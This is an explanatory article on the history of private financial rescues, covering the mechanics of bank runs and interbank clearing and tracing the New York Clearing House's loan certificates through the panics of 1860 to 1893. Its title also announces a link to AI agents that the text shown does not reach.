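# Private rescues of financial systems without a state lender, from the bank clearinghouses to AI agents

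## Bank runs, clearing, and what a lender of last resort does

A private rescue is emergency support for a financial firm, or for a whole market, that private parties pay for. A public body may bring the payers together, but it puts in no money of its own. American banks organized such rescues from the 1850s on, when the country had no central bank, and private rescues continued after the Federal Reserve opened in 1914. In 1998, the Federal Reserve Bank of New York called together a group of large banks and brokers, which put money into the hedge fund Long-Term Capital Management. In 2026, private contributors rescued a lending system that runs as software on a blockchain. This history also bears on the newer question of whether the companies behind AI agents (AI systems that act on their own over many steps, for instance by trading or paying) could contain one another's failures in a similar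 way.

To follow these cases, a reader needs to know how a bank run works, how banks clear checks, and what a central bank does as lender of last resort. A lender of last resort lends to solvent firms that are short of cash when nobody else will.

### How a sound bank runs out of cash

Suppose a bank has $100 of deposits and $10 of equity, which is its owners' money. It keeps $20 in cash and has lent out the other $90. The borrowers will repay their loans in full, but over months and years. Depositors can withdraw their money at any time, though on most days few do.

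Now suppose depositors withdraw $20, which empties the vault. To pay the next person in line, the bank must borrow or sell loans, and a buyer who knows the bank needs cash by tonight will not offer full price. At 80 cents on the dollar, the bank must sell $50 of loans to raise $40, and the $10 loss uses up all its equity.

| | At the start | After $20 of withdrawals | After $60 of withdrawals |
|---|---|---|---|
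| Cash | $20 | $0 | $0 |
| Loans | $90 | $90 | $40 |
| Deposits | $100 | $80 | $40 |
| Equity | $10 | $10 | $0 |

Any withdrawal beyond $60 comes at the expense of the depositors still waiting. If they all withdrew their money, the bank could raise only $92 ($20 of cash and $72 from the loans), and the last $8 of claims would go unpaid. When its vault ran out, the bank was merely illiquid, meaning that it lacked cash that day. The forced sales made it insolvent, meaning that it owed more than its assets were worth.

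Depositors can do the same arithmetic, so a run can be rational. *Banks and Liquidity Creation* (Diamond 2007) shows this with an example of 100 depositors, using a simplified version of the model in *Bank Runs, Deposit Insurance, and Liquidity* (Diamond and Dybvig 2000, a reprint of their 1983 paper). Each person deposits $1. The bank's investments double if it holds them for two periods, but return only the original dollar if it cashes them in after one. It promises $1.28 to anyone who withdraws early and about $1.81 to anyone who waits. Twenty-five people will need their money early. If only they withdraw, the bank cashes in $32 of investments, the remaining $68 grows to $136, and the other 75 get their $1.81 each. But if 79 people withdraw early, the bank owes them $101.12 and has only $100, so nothing is left for those who wait. In this example, even a depositor who doesn't need the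 money early should withdraw if they expect more than about 56 percent of depositors to do so. A false newspaper story can therefore start a run even among people who know it is false, as long as they think enough others will act on it.

In Los Angeles in 1910, a crowd gathered at the Merchants National Bank to see a famous boxer deposit his money. Other people mistook the crowd for a bank run and started a real one.

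*Bank Failures* (Correia, Luck and Verner, 2026) uses two thresholds to show when a run can cause the failure of a bank that would otherwise have survived. Let D stand for deposits, C for cash, L for loans, and ρ for the share of the loans' value that a forced closure destroys. If each dollar of loans will eventually return less than (D − C)/L, the bank is insolvent whatever its depositors do. In the example above, that threshold is 80/90, or 89 cents. If each dollar will return more than (D − C)/((1 − ρ)L), the bank can pay everyone even after a forced closure, so nobody has a reason to run. With ρ at one-fifth, that threshold is $1.11. Between 89 cents and $1.11, the bank's survival depends on whether depositors expect one another to run.

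Other banks can shrink this zone by lending. If they will lend 90 cents against each dollar of loans, the upper threshold drops from $1.11 to 99 cents. The example bank, whose loans return a full dollar, could then borrow $81, add its $20 of cash, and pay off every depositor. This is the basic case for a private rescue. Such a rescue is limited, however, because lending cannot move the lower threshold.

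The historical record suggests that many troubled banks were insolvent. Correia, Luck and Verner (2026), in *Bank Runs With and Without Bank Failure*, used language models to search old newspapers and found 3,984 runs on American banks between 1863 and 1934. Of the 2,042 runs up to 1913, 710 ended in failure. Over the whole period, a run raised the chance of failure by 59 percentage points for the weakest tenth of national banks and by only about 10 points for the strongest tenth. In their review, they estimate that runs on solvent banks accounted for between 8 and 22 percent of national bank failures before deposit insurance. The low estimate assumes that failure itself destroyed none of a bank's value, and the high estimate assumes that it destroyed a fifth. On average, the assets of a failed national bank covered about 75 percent of what it owed.

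So a rescuer who lends to every bank in trouble will lend to many that cannot repay, and has perhaps a night to work out which ones those are. But sound banks sometimes needed help too. Many of those that survived runs did so because other banks lent to them, their owners brought in cash, or they suspended convertibility, which means they refused to pay out deposits in cash while checks went on circulating.

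Trouble at one bank also spreads to others that have done nothing wrong. A fire sale is a forced sale so large or hurried that it lowers the price of the assets and causes losses for others who hold them. A second bank might have the same opening balance sheet as the first and face no run. If the first bank's selling lowers the market price of such loans by one-ninth, the second bank's $90 of loans is worth $80 and its equity is gone, at least on paper. Its depositors then have reason to worry too. Depositors who cannot tell which banks hold the bad loans may withdraw from all of them. Banks that call in loans to raise cash also force their borrowers to cut production, which makes the remaining loans less likely to be repaid.

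### Net clearing

Banks were also tied together more directly, through the checks their customers wrote to one another. *Clearinghouse loan certificates as interbank loans in the United States, 1860–1913* (Hoag, 2016) gives the simplest case. Customers of Bank A have written $100 of checks that ended up at Bank B, so A owes B $100. Customers of B have written $300 of checks that ended up at A, so B owes A $300. If the banks settled each debt separately, porters would carry $400 across town. If the banks offset the debts, one porter carries $200 from B to A.

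A clearinghouse is an association that does this for all its members at once. Every bank brings in the checks it holds on the others and learns the single amount it owes or is due for the day. The total owed equals the total due. Later in the day, the debtor banks deliver the cash they owe, and the clearinghouse passes it to the creditor banks.

Netting saves a lot of cash, but it carries a risk that a two-bank example doesn't show. Suppose a third bank, C, owes B $100 and B owes A $100. After netting, B owes nothing, C must pay in $100, and A is due $100. If C fails after the banks exchange checks but before they settle, A is left $100 short, even though it never accepted a check drawn on C. The New York Clearing House made the banks that had exchanged checks with the defaulter advance the missing cash. Other clearinghouses removed the defaulter's items and recalculated the balances without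 it. Under either rule, B must pay the $100, though it had expected to pay nothing that day.

Members therefore had good reason to care about one another's financial health. As Hoag explains, the clearinghouse itself did not guarantee the settlement. It was a voluntary association that relied for protection on choosing members carefully and examining them. In a panic, these practices gave the banks some idea of which members deserved help.

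If the banks or their customers lose confidence altogether, everyone needs far more cash than before. Walter Bagehot's *Lombard Street* (1873), a book on the London money market, gives an example. A dealer, No. 1, has borrowed £50,000 from No. 2 and pledged government bills as security. To repay, he needs the bills back so that he can sell or pledge them elsewhere. In normal times No. 2 releases them in exchange for a check. In a panic No. 2 insists on banknotes, No. 1 has none, and he fails. No. 2 then cannot pay No. 3, who cannot pay No. 4, even though each of them may have owned enough that morning to cover his debts.

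### Bagehot's rule, and the power to create money

Bagehot wanted the Bank of England to stop such chains by lending. His advice, as now summarized, was to lend freely in a panic to solvent borrowers, on good collateral, at a high rate of interest. The lender should lend freely because refusing even one borrower with good security frightens the rest of the market, which hears of it within half an hour. The collateral protects the lender from loss, and the high rate protects its reserve by keeping away people who would borrow only as a precaution. Tucker's *The lender of last resort and modern central banking* restates the rule for today's central banks and adds that they should lend early.

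In the modern wording, the test is whether the borrower is solvent. Bagehot looked mainly at the collateral offered, and he thought the unsound were "a feeble minority" whom the Bank could safely turn away. That may well have been true of London's merchants and bankers as a whole, but it fits less well with the evidence on American banks that failed, most of which had lost too much on their loans for any lender to save.

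His own example shows that a lender of last resort most needs a supply of cash that can grow, because a lender with a fixed stock can follow the rule perfectly and still run out. When the London firm of Overend, Gurney collapsed in May 1866, the Bank of England had about £5.8 million in its reserve. Within days it lent £13 million, the reserve fell to nothing, and the government had to help.

A modern central bank does not face that limit in its own currency, because it can create money. Banks settle their debts with one another using balances at the central bank, which it can increase at will so long as people trust the currency to hold its value. Diamond cites the power to tax as another advantage the state has. A private deposit insurer might itself fail in a general run. To rule that out, it would have to hold so much cash that the banking system could no longer turn deposits into long-term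 loans.

A private group can only move existing cash around or persuade people to accept a substitute. Ten banks like the one in the table would have $1,000 of deposits and $200 of cash among them. If depositors withdrew everything from one bank, it would need $80 on top of its own $20, and the other nine could supply that and still keep $100. If depositors at all ten wanted a quarter of their money, they would want $250, which is $50 more than the banks hold together. In Bagehot's panic, banks couldn't bring in new cash from outside either, because everybody who had money held on to it. That leaves the substitute, and the clearinghouses used the loan certificate, a paper that member banks accepted from one another in place of cash.

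### Who pays, and who would rather not

Emergency money has reached failing firms in three ways. In the American panics before 1914, private banks put up the money because no state lender existed. In 1998 the central bank called the creditors together, and they put up the money without any from the central bank. In the third arrangement, the central bank or the government lends its own funds, and Tucker stresses that the public eventually bears any loss through higher taxes, lower spending or inflation. Doubtful cases can be classified by whose money is at risk if the borrower does not repay. Raising private money at a public body's request also creates a particular bargaining problem, because each firm can wonder whether the state would pay if the talks broke down.

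Economists disagree about how far the state is needed. Advocates of free banking, who would abolish central banks, argue that a clearinghouse owned by its members can look after their common interest. Tucker, a former deputy governor of the Bank of England, doubts this because much of the damage from bank failures falls on people outside any such group. Some evidence supports the free-banking view. In their study of runs, Correia and colleagues found that national banks in cities with a clearinghouse were more likely to survive a run. But those cities were also bigger commercial centers, and clearinghouses picked their members, so part of the difference may be due to the banks themselves.

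Even inside the group, each bank has a reason to free ride, which means benefiting from a rescue while leaving the others to pay for it. In the ten-bank example, the nine healthy banks all gain if the tenth survives, but eight of them could cover the $80 with $10 each, and the ninth would be just as safe without paying. If two or three banks reason this way, the group may never raise the $80. Whether a creditor joins depends on what it stands to lose and what it expects the others to do, and the same is true in almost every later case.

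Moral hazard is the added risk that people take when they expect others to bear the losses. A bank whose depositors count on a rescue can make riskier loans without setting off a run. Those who lend to banks change their behavior too. *Limited Commitment and Central Bank Lending* (Goodfriend and Lacker, 1999) describes investors who put short-term money wherever the yield is highest and rely on the central bank to finance a quick exit. Announcing a strict policy does little to deter them, because a central bank responsible for the whole system will be inclined to lend whenever a refusal might set off a crisis.

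A private lender can refuse more easily because it has no reason to subsidize an insolvent customer. But when banks guarantee one another's debts, the hazard returns among the members, since a careless bank can rely on the careful ones' guarantee. Hoag notes that cautious banks might therefore become less willing to cooperate if the same risky members kept asking for help.

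## 1853 to 1873: how banks made a substitute for cash

New York's banks founded their clearinghouse in 1853 and adopted its constitution in June 1854. The panic of 1857 led most of them to stop redeeming their notes in specie, meaning gold and silver coin. Hoag describes how their leaders worked out during the panic that banks that have stopped paying out cash can still make loans, provided they all lend at once. Suppose Banks A and B each lend $100, and each borrower writes a check to a customer of the other bank. The two checks cancel at the clearinghouse, and neither bank loses any cash. But if both borrowers pay customers of Bank A, B must pay A $100 in cash. A bank that fears this will not lend, just when merchants and brokers most need credit. The loan certificate dealt with this problem by letting B pay in paper instead of cash.

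Historians disagree about whether the banks first issued such paper in 1857. Timberlake (2014), in *Clearing House Currency*, counts the 1857 issues. The banker James Cannon, in a volume for the National Monetary Commission (1910), puts the first issue in November 1860. They differ mostly over definition. Gorton and Tallman (2016), in *How Did Pre-Fed Banking Panics End?*, note that the "Metropolitan certificates" of 1857 served a comparable purpose but think the liability behind them was different enough to need its own name. The banks were experimenting with emergency paper by 1857, but the rules they used again in 1873 date from 1860.

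In the autumn of 1860 deposits shrank, and after Abraham Lincoln's election some of the best firms in the city could not borrow on their short-term notes even at 24 percent. The banks agreed in November that any member could deposit commercial bills or government securities with a committee of five and receive certificates for 75 percent of their value. The certificates paid 7 percent interest, and members could use them for 30 days to settle with each other. The banks capped the issue at $5 million and raised the cap to $10 million on December 3. They also agreed to treat all their specie as "a common fund for mutual aid and protection," which the committee could move from one bank to another.

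The committee issued the first certificates on November 23. The amount outstanding peaked at $6.86 million a month later, and the banks retired the last of it on March 9, 1861. Commercial paper that had not sold at 20 percent now sold at 7 or 8 percent. Cannon credits the certificates, but he was an insider who later sat on New York's loan committee. The banks also began pooling specie under the same agreement, so it is hard to separate the two effects. They issued certificates again during the Civil War, including $22.6 million in 1861–62, backed by receipts for the government bonds they were buying.

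### How a certificate worked

An issue required the approval of three-quarters of the members. The loan committee then met every day while the panic lasted. It met after the banks had exchanged checks and before they had to settle, so a bank knew what it owed when it applied.

Suppose Bank B owes Bank A $200 that day and wants to keep its cash for depositors. It offers the committee some of its loans to merchants as collateral, and the committee values them. The committee usually refused to lend against at least 25 percent of the collateral's value, a deduction called the haircut. With a 25 percent haircut, B pledges about $267 of loans to get $200 of certificates. (In New York, the actual certificates came in denominations of $5,000 and $10,000.) If the committee later doubts the collateral, it can ask for more.

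At the settlement, B gives the certificates to the clearinghouse manager, who passes them on to A. B still has its $200 in cash, and A has an interest-earning claim instead of the cash it expected. At 6 percent a year, B owes $1 a month, which the clearinghouse collects and pays to A. B also keeps earning interest on the loans it has pledged. If those loans yield 4.5 percent, they bring in $12 a year, the same amount B owes in interest on the certificates.

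If Bank A owes money to Bank C the next day, it can pay with B's certificates, and C then earns the interest. A debtor bank could also pay partly in certificates and partly in cash. Cannon gives the example of a bank that owes $500,000 and pays $300,000 of it in certificates. Under the 1860 rules, every creditor bank had to take the same proportion of certificates, so none could insist on cash.

To recover its collateral, B has to get back the certificates that carry its name. It tells the committee it wants to redeem them, and the committee announces a date on which they will stop earning interest. After that, the holder has no reason to keep them. It is unclear from the surviving records how the holder then got its money. Hoag thinks the holder most likely sent the certificates through the daily clearing, like checks drawn on B.

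The 7 percent interest on certificates did not encourage banks to redeem them until the panic was over. According to the New Bagehot Project's *Broad-Based Emergency Liquidity*, a case study of 1873, good commercial paper yielded about 7 percent that summer, 12.5 percent in September and 17 percent in October. Certificates were therefore cheap for the borrower during the panic and became expensive only when market rates fell. These terms were more lenient than Bagehot's advice to charge a high rate during a panic. The accepting bank was lending at little more than half the market rate in September and less than half in October.

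Now suppose that B fails while its certificates are outstanding. The committee sells the collateral, which fetches only $150, and B has nothing else with which to pay. The surviving members share the remaining $50 in proportion to their capital and surplus, meaning the money their owners put in and the profits they have kept. With three survivors, the division might look like this:

| Surviving bank | Capital and surplus | Share of the loss |
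|---|---|---|
| A (holds the certificates) | $500 | $25 |
| C | $300 | $15 |
| D | $200 | $10 |

Bank A gets back $150 from the collateral and $25 from C and D. If it had made the same loan alone, it would have lost the full $50. The collateral had to lose 44 percent of its value to cause this loss, and a fall of up to 25 percent would have cost the other banks nothing. Joint liability made it easier for A to accept paper from a bank it might not have trusted, but it also exposed C and D to losses on a loan they had not chosen to make.

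### Holding the members to it

On September 24, 1873, the members voted unanimously that the manager should expel any bank that did not take full part in the arrangement. An expelled bank would lose the use of the clearinghouse, and the public would probably conclude that it was unsound.

The best-known refusal was the Chemical Bank's, but accounts of it differ. Gorton and Tallman write, without giving a date, that the clearinghouse suspended Chemical for three months for refusing to accept loan certificates. The New Bagehot Project places the episode in 1873. The bank's own *History of the Chemical Bank* dates it to the winter of 1860–61 and gives a different reason. According to a committee report of November 27, 1860, which the book reprints, Chemical's president was willing to settle in loan certificates but "positively declined" to join the rest of the agreement, which included pooling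 specie. The other banks gave him until December 1, after which they would neither take checks on Chemical nor collect them through the clearinghouse. They readmitted the bank on March 15, 1861.

The earlier date is more convincing because the history quotes the members' resolution and newspaper comments from that December, and the length of the exclusion matches Cannon's account of an unnamed bank suspended for more than three months. Chemical was therefore punished mainly for keeping its coin to itself. In their resolution, the members essentially accused it of free riding, saying it would "share equally with the others in the benefits" of measures it would not support.

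The punishment did Chemical little visible harm. Its deposits grew from $2.33 million in June 1860 to $3.51 million the following April, and some people took its refusal as a sign of strength. Only a bank with plenty of coin could withstand being shut out, but weaker banks had the most to gain from joining anyway.

### The panic of 1873

By 1873 New York banks held much of the country's spare cash as deposits from banks elsewhere. Seven of them held 70 to 80 percent of these deposits. Many of the city's banks lent such money to stockbrokers through call loans, which were secured on shares and which the bank could demand back at any time. Any one bank could raise cash by calling in its loans, but if they all did so at once, the brokers would have to sell shares in a falling market.

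On September 18, 1873, the merchant bank Jay Cooke & Co., which had lost heavily on railroads, closed. Depositors ran on banks across New York City, and on September 20 the New York Stock Exchange shut for the first time. That day the clearinghouse members voted unanimously to issue $10 million of certificates. They soon authorized another $10 million, on September 22 according to *Reallocating Liquidity to Resolve a Crisis* (Anderson, Hachem and Zhang, 2021), or on September 24 according to the New Bagehot Project, which relies on the *New York Times*. On September 27 the banks promised to issue whatever amount the crisis required.

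The committee issued $22 million in the first eight days and $26.57 million in all. The amount outstanding peaked at $22.41 million, about 37 percent of the members' average reserves over the previous two years. Clearinghouses in other cities, including Boston, Philadelphia and St. Louis, issued certificates for the first time. In New York, the certificates still circulated only between banks. In the view of most legal commentators, this exempted them from a 10 percent federal tax on private banknotes, but it also meant that banks could not use them to pay depositors who wanted cash.

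Depositors withdrew so much cash that the members' holdings of legal tender notes, the government's paper money, fell from $33.8 million on September 20 to $15.8 million four days later and $5.8 million by October 14. The banks responded with two further measures.

The banks again pooled their reserves so that the committee could move cash from one bank to another, which it first did on September 25. The banks with large deposits from the rest of the country needed this most, because those deposits, which they had attracted by paying interest, were leaving fastest. More cautious banks, which paid no interest, went along in the hope that the clearinghouse would later ban such payments. O. M. W. Sprague, who wrote the standard early history of these panics, reports that their efforts to get a ban failed.

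The banks also partly suspended convertibility. Banks outside New York could still withdraw their money, and depositors at New York banks could still take out small sums, but anyone who wanted a large amount received a check that the bank had certified as good and "payable through the Clearing House." These checks soon traded at a discount to cash. The clearinghouse also stopped publishing figures for individual banks. The banks resumed full payment around November 1, and the last certificates were redeemed on January 14, 1874.

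The clearinghouse put its own members' interests first. When the stock exchange asked it to guarantee brokers' overdrafts and to stop collecting call loans for ten days, the committee declined, saying this would endanger its members.

The US Treasury also put about $13 million into the market by buying government bonds. Cannon writes that the announcement of these purchases and the first certificates ended the worst of the panic within three days. That is hard to believe, since the banks' cash reserves kept falling for another three weeks. Sprague found that most of the Treasury's money went to savings banks, which held on to it. The Comptroller of the Currency, the federal official who supervised national banks, later judged that the certificates had come too late to restore confidence. The rescue kept almost all the member banks open, but the wider economy still went through a depression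 that lasted about five years.

### Who received the certificates

Anderson and colleagues used the clearinghouse's minutes and ledgers to find out which banks the certificates helped. In 1873, only 33 of the 61 members received them, although Cannon had written that strong New York banks nearly always took certificates along with the weak ones to show solidarity. The banks that took them were on average weaker to begin with and lost more deposits.

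| Average per bank | Received certificates | Received none |
|---|---|---|
| Cash as a share of deposits before the panic | 12.4% | 20.1% |
| Equity as a share of the balance sheet | 25.1% | 34.5% |
| Owed to other banks, same basis | 19.2% | 5.7% |
| Change in deposits, September 20 to October 21 | −32.8% | −13.9% |

In the last days of September, the size of each issue of certificates had a correlation of 0.8 with what the receiving bank owed at the clearinghouse. The interest records show that banks spent every certificate they took out. By December 6, both groups had about the same ratio of cash to deposits as on September 20. Anderson and colleagues conclude that the certificates moved cash to where it was needed. That is plausible, but the final ratios also reflect the suspension and the recovery, since by December the panic had been over for weeks and deposits were coming back.

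### Why a free market could do worse

To compare the banks' substitute for cash with lending between banks at an agreed rate, Anderson and colleagues built a model based on the Diamond–Dybvig account of bank runs. Each bank has $1 of deposits. Some depositors must withdraw today, and the others wait only if they think their bank could pay everyone today. Banks with spare cash lend it to banks that are short, at an interest rate that balances supply and demand.

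If the banks together have enough cash for everyone who must withdraw, the market sends it where it is needed and there are no runs. If they don't, borrowers bid up the interest rate, and this makes some banks fail that could have survived at a lower one. Let C be a bank's cash per dollar of deposits, L its loans, i the interest the loans earn, and r the rate at which it can borrow. In a full run the bank has to borrow 1 − C and will owe (1 − C)(1 + r), while its loans will bring in (1 + i)L. It can therefore survive only if C is at least

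1 − (1 + i)L/(1 + r).

The higher r is, the more cash the bank needs. Each borrower considers only whether the rate is worth paying, and ignores that its borrowing raises the rate for everyone else.

The study estimates that the free-market interest rate in 1873 would have been 9.4 percent, compared with the clearinghouse's 7 percent. With L at 93.2 cents and i at 4 percent, a bank would have needed 11.4 cents of cash per dollar of deposits to survive at the market rate, but only 9.4 cents at the clearinghouse's rate. The study assumes that banks' cash was spread evenly between 6.8 and 31.1 cents per dollar of deposits. If so, about 19 percent of the banks would have failed in a free market and about 11 percent with certificates.

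The clearinghouse could hold the rate down because it could force cash to move between banks. In the model, the banks with the least cash get no certificates. They must pay cash for their own checks but accept certificates for checks drawn on other banks, so their cash drains to banks that can still be saved. Overall welfare, measured by the economy's cash and output, is 2 percent higher than with a free market, which closes almost half the gap between the free market and the best possible outcome. This gain comes from making the depositors of the abandoned banks worse off.

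The 2 percent depends on strong assumptions. Nobody knows how much cash depositors needed in 1873. Anderson and colleagues chose 21.2 cents per dollar of deposits because that figure makes 7 percent the right rate in their model, so the estimate assumes that the bankers chose well. The real committee also gave certificates to banks with relatively little cash, whereas the model's committee refuses the weakest. The two match better among the banks that survived, where those that owed the most on checks got the most certificates. But New York had no formal market in loans between banks in 1873, only the call loans, which worked badly in a panic. *Liquidity Reallocation and Run Resolution* (Anderson, Hachem and Zhang, 2023), an updated version of the study, therefore treats its estimate as a lower bound on the benefit.

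Certificates could not have saved every bank, because the members held an average of 18.9 cents of cash per dollar of deposits and depositors needed 21.2 cents. No matter how the members divided the cash, it could cover withdrawals at no more than 89 percent of the banks.

Only one member is known to have failed, the National Bank of the Commonwealth, whose solvency people had doubted for years. It had stopped paying by September 20, two days before the committee issued the first certificates, and its creditors eventually lost nothing. No member failed after that. In the model, the reason is the partial suspension, which cut withdrawals to about 8.3 cents per dollar of deposits, well below the cash available.

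Suspension shifted losses to depositors who could not get their money. Anderson and colleagues calculate that it was worthwhile only if these depositors lost, on average, less than 22.5 cents for each dollar they needed and could not withdraw. In late September, brokers were selling cash for certified checks at a premium of about 5 percent, which suggests a much smaller loss. But not everyone could reach a broker, and if a fifth of these depositors got no use from their money, the average loss would exceed 22.5 cents. So suspension may have done more harm than good overall, even though it kept the banks open.

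In the same model, certificates can move as much cash as a pool when enough checks pass between banks. They also pay interest to the banks that give up cash, whereas a pool takes it without compensation. This may help explain why New York never pooled reserves again. Sprague's explanation is that the cautious banks had subsidized the others in 1873 and got nothing for it. Some banks had also accepted special deposits that lay outside the pool. These explanations are compatible, because the strong banks had good reason to refuse another pool, and with certificates available, their refusal did the others little harm. The Chemical Bank had already accepted the certificates and refused the pool in 1860.

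### Who was doing the lending?

Economists describe the certificates differently. Gorton and Tallman argue that the members became "a single large bank" by jointly guaranteeing them. Timberlake sees the clearinghouse as a private central bank, because it issued certificates beyond the reserves it held. Hoag argues that the certificates were essentially loans from one member bank to another, and that the clearinghouse only arranged them.

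The interest payments of 1873 support Hoag. A lender normally keeps the interest on its loans, but the clearinghouse passed essentially all of it on to the banks that held certificates. In the records that Anderson and colleagues collected, the 33 banks that took out certificates paid an average of $8,877 in interest, or about $293,000 in all. They received an average of $4,748 for holding other banks' certificates, and the 26 other banks in the data received an average of $5,240. Together these receipts also come to about $293,000. More than half of the interest went to banks that had taken out certificates themselves. Hoag finds that in 1884 and 1893 about a quarter of the banks that took out certificates lent more than they borrowed, so a list of borrowers is a poor guide to which banks needed help.

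The clearinghouse also had almost no money of its own to lend. It was funded by annual dues and paid out the cash from each settlement the same day. When B paid with certificates, it kept $200 in cash that A would otherwise have received.

Hoag's main test is the failure of a large borrower, the Metropolitan National Bank, which took out more than $7 million of certificates in 1884 and failed that November with a large part still outstanding. If the clearinghouse had stood between borrower and lender, as a modern futures clearinghouse does, it should have paid the holders promptly and kept up their interest. Interest on $5 million would have been $300,000 a year, more than the association's annual expenses, so it would have had to ask its members for extra money. Hoag found no sign in its minutes that it did. The committee held some of the collateral, a block of railroad bonds, for more than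 a year in the hope of a better price, and the last of Metropolitan's certificates were not redeemed until September 1886. The joint guarantee apparently covered eventual payment but not its timing.

This is a single case, and Hoag relies partly on the absence of a record. The certificates also differed from ordinary loans between banks because the committee decided who could borrow, the members fixed the rate, the creditor could not refuse, and everyone shared the final loss. In 1873, when the members also pooled their reserves, they came closer to acting as Gorton and Tallman's single bank than they ever did again. Even then, there is no evidence that they guaranteed one another's deposits. Hoag is right about where the money came from, but the other two accounts better describe how much control the group had over it. Timberlake's comparison with a central bank fails because the New York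 certificates of 1873 could settle debts between members at the clearinghouse but could not increase the cash the banks had for their depositors.

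## 1884 to 1893: panics contained early, and one that was not

Certificates could not add to the cash in New York's banks, but this mattered little when only a few banks were in trouble. In 1884 and 1890 the New York Clearing House authorized certificates on the day a large member failed to settle, and the city's banks kept paying depositors in cash. In 1893 it issued them, but six weeks later the banks still restricted cash payments to depositors.

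### 1884: Marine National and Metropolitan National

On May 6, 1884, the brokerage firm Grant and Ward failed, and its large creditor, Marine National Bank, had to close. The clearinghouse examined Marine, found misconduct and too few sound assets, and announced that it would not help. A week later, news came out that the president of Second National Bank had taken about $3 million. On May 14, Metropolitan National Bank, which was rumored to be linked to fraudulent speculation in railroad shares, closed owing $575,000 at the clearinghouse.

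This time the committee decided to help. One of its members had a team of examiners ready at his bank. They inspected Metropolitan at once and reported that its capital was intact. The clearinghouse members voted unanimously that day to issue certificates, and Metropolitan reopened the next morning.

By June 6 the committee had issued $24.9 million of certificates, according to *United States*, a New Bagehot Project case study of this panic. In *Close but not a Central Bank*, Moen and Tallman (2013) used the clearinghouse's minutes to trace the borrowing bank by bank, and found that Metropolitan alone took $7.54 million, more than three times its cash reserves.

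Metropolitan needed so much because its deposits fell from $7.4 million on May 17 to $1.7 million two weeks later. About two-thirds of its deposits had come from other banks, and Gorton and Tallman think these banks mostly moved their money elsewhere in New York. Certificates work well against this kind of run. Suppose a bank in Ohio moves $100,000 from Metropolitan to another member. Metropolitan owes that member $100,000 at the next clearing and pays in certificates. The Ohio bank still has its deposit, the other member has a claim that earns 6 percent, and no cash has left the city.

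Metropolitan wound itself up in November, still owing more than $5 million on its certificates, so the examiners may have been too generous in May. Gorton and Tallman nonetheless count the case as a success because the bank closed months after the panic rather than during it. On this view, the clearinghouse was giving everyone else time, and saving Metropolitan was secondary.

The Comptroller of the Currency credited the quick issue of certificates with stopping the panic, and compared it favorably with the slower response of 1873. But speed was only part of the reason, because the problem was easier than in 1873. New York was not short of cash in 1884. One banker told the *New York Times* that there was "more money than we know what to do with," and when the Treasury offered to repay $10 million of government debt a month early, people in the market laughed at the idea.

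### 1890: nine banks lend for a day

The panic of 1890 started when the Bank of England unexpectedly raised its interest rate on November 7. A false report of another rise reached New York three days later. On November 11 the brokerage firm Decker Howell stopped paying. The Bank of North America had lent it large sums and was now $900,000 short at the clearinghouse.

That morning the presidents of nine member banks heard about the shortfall. Each bank lent the Bank of North America $100,000 against securities, under the supervision of the banker J. P. Morgan, and the Bank of North America settled its debts that day. The members also authorized certificates. On November 12 the Bank of North America took out $900,000 in certificates and used them to repay the nine lenders.

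The swap dealt with free riding. Nine banks had taken a risk that benefited all the members, and a day later the joint guarantee spread that risk across all of them. The nine could act quickly partly because they had reason to expect the others would soon share it.

The clearinghouse issued certificates to two more members, $500,000 to the Mechanics and Traders Bank and $95,000 to the North River Bank. The clearinghouse examined the Bank of North America and the Mechanics and Traders Bank and declared both sound within four days. A state examiner closed the North River Bank, the only member to fail, on November 12, and the clearinghouse then refused it further certificates.

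The clearinghouse issued $16.65 million in certificates in all, by the New Bagehot Project's count. The certificates were again only part of the relief. Moen and Tallman point out that the Treasury had put far larger sums into the market in August and September, before the panic began.

### 1893: an early start that was not enough

The panic of 1893 began with runs on banks in the interior, which then withdrew the money they kept in New York. Many people also feared that the government would run out of gold and abandon the gold standard. Leonard (2022) describes the certificates of 1893 as a precaution against the withdrawals by interior banks. The members authorized them on June 15, and the committee issued the first on June 21, when no New York member was in serious difficulty.

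Cash kept leaving the banks. The clearinghouse required its members to hold reserves equal to a quarter of their deposits, and in early July together they were about $5 million short. On August 3 the banks sharply cut cash shipments to the interior, and they soon became reluctant to pay cash in the city too. By August 11 the shortfall had reached $16 million.

| | 1884 | 1890 | 1893 |
|---|---|---|---|
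| First certificates issued | May 15 | November 12 | June 21 |
| Total issued | $24.9 million | $16.6 million | $41.5 million |
| Peak amount, as a share of members' cash reserves | 32% | 20% | 40% |
| Share of members that borrowed | 31% | 36% | 54% |
| Share taken by the six biggest borrowers | 81% | about 60% | 42% |
| Suspension of convertibility | None | None | August 3 to September 2 |

Most of these figures come from Moen and Tallman. They put the six banks' share in 1884 at 89 percent, but they calculate it from a lower total, $22.6 million, which also appears in their tables. With either total, six banks did most of the borrowing in 1884, whereas more than half the members borrowed in 1893.

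The certificates could not stop these losses, because they were of no use to a bank in Ohio that wanted money for its own depositors. Cash that a member saved by settling in certificates could still leave the city the next day.

Even so, the New York banks still had cash. Their deposits were between $375 million and $400 million, so a $16 million shortfall left them with roughly $80 million. Sprague thought that the banks suspended because the withdrawals fell unevenly. A few large banks held most of the country banks' money and must have lost cash much faster than the rest. With pooling abandoned, the committee could no longer move cash to them. Sprague admitted that he had no figures for individual banks, so his explanation is a reasonable guess.

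### How far the big banks acted together

The clearinghouse could have used the certificates more as a central bank would. If every large bank had taken certificates in proportion to its size, whether it needed them or not, each could have settled in certificates and lent the cash it saved. Cannon's account suggests that the strong banks did roughly this, but Moen and Tallman found little sign of it in the borrowing records. Only two of the six largest banks took certificates in 1884, two in 1890 and four in 1893. In each panic the six together took between a fifth and just over a quarter of the total.

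Their general conclusion is that banks borrowed when they were short. They also write that the large banks behaved more like a central bank in 1884 and 1890 than in the severe panics. These findings are consistent if the large banks' role is judged by what they lent. In the two milder panics, most of the largest banks took no certificates of their own and lent by accepting other banks' certificates. By 1893 several big banks were borrowing from the others. First National took $4 million in certificates, and Chase took more than its owners' capital and surplus. A central bank would have lent most when the panic was worst, but these banks had less to spare then.

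The committee could do little to change this. It could approve or refuse a bank's request, but it had no power to make a bank take certificates or put cash into the market. The members would also share any loss on the certificates, which gave them a reason to limit the amount issued.

Joint liability also raised the opposite worry, moral hazard. Hoag tested for it using each New York bank's net borrowing in 1893, defined as the certificates it took out minus those it held from other banks. If risky banks had exploited the guarantee, those that looked riskiest before the panic should have been the largest net borrowers. Hoag found that pre-panic measures of risk did not explain net borrowing.

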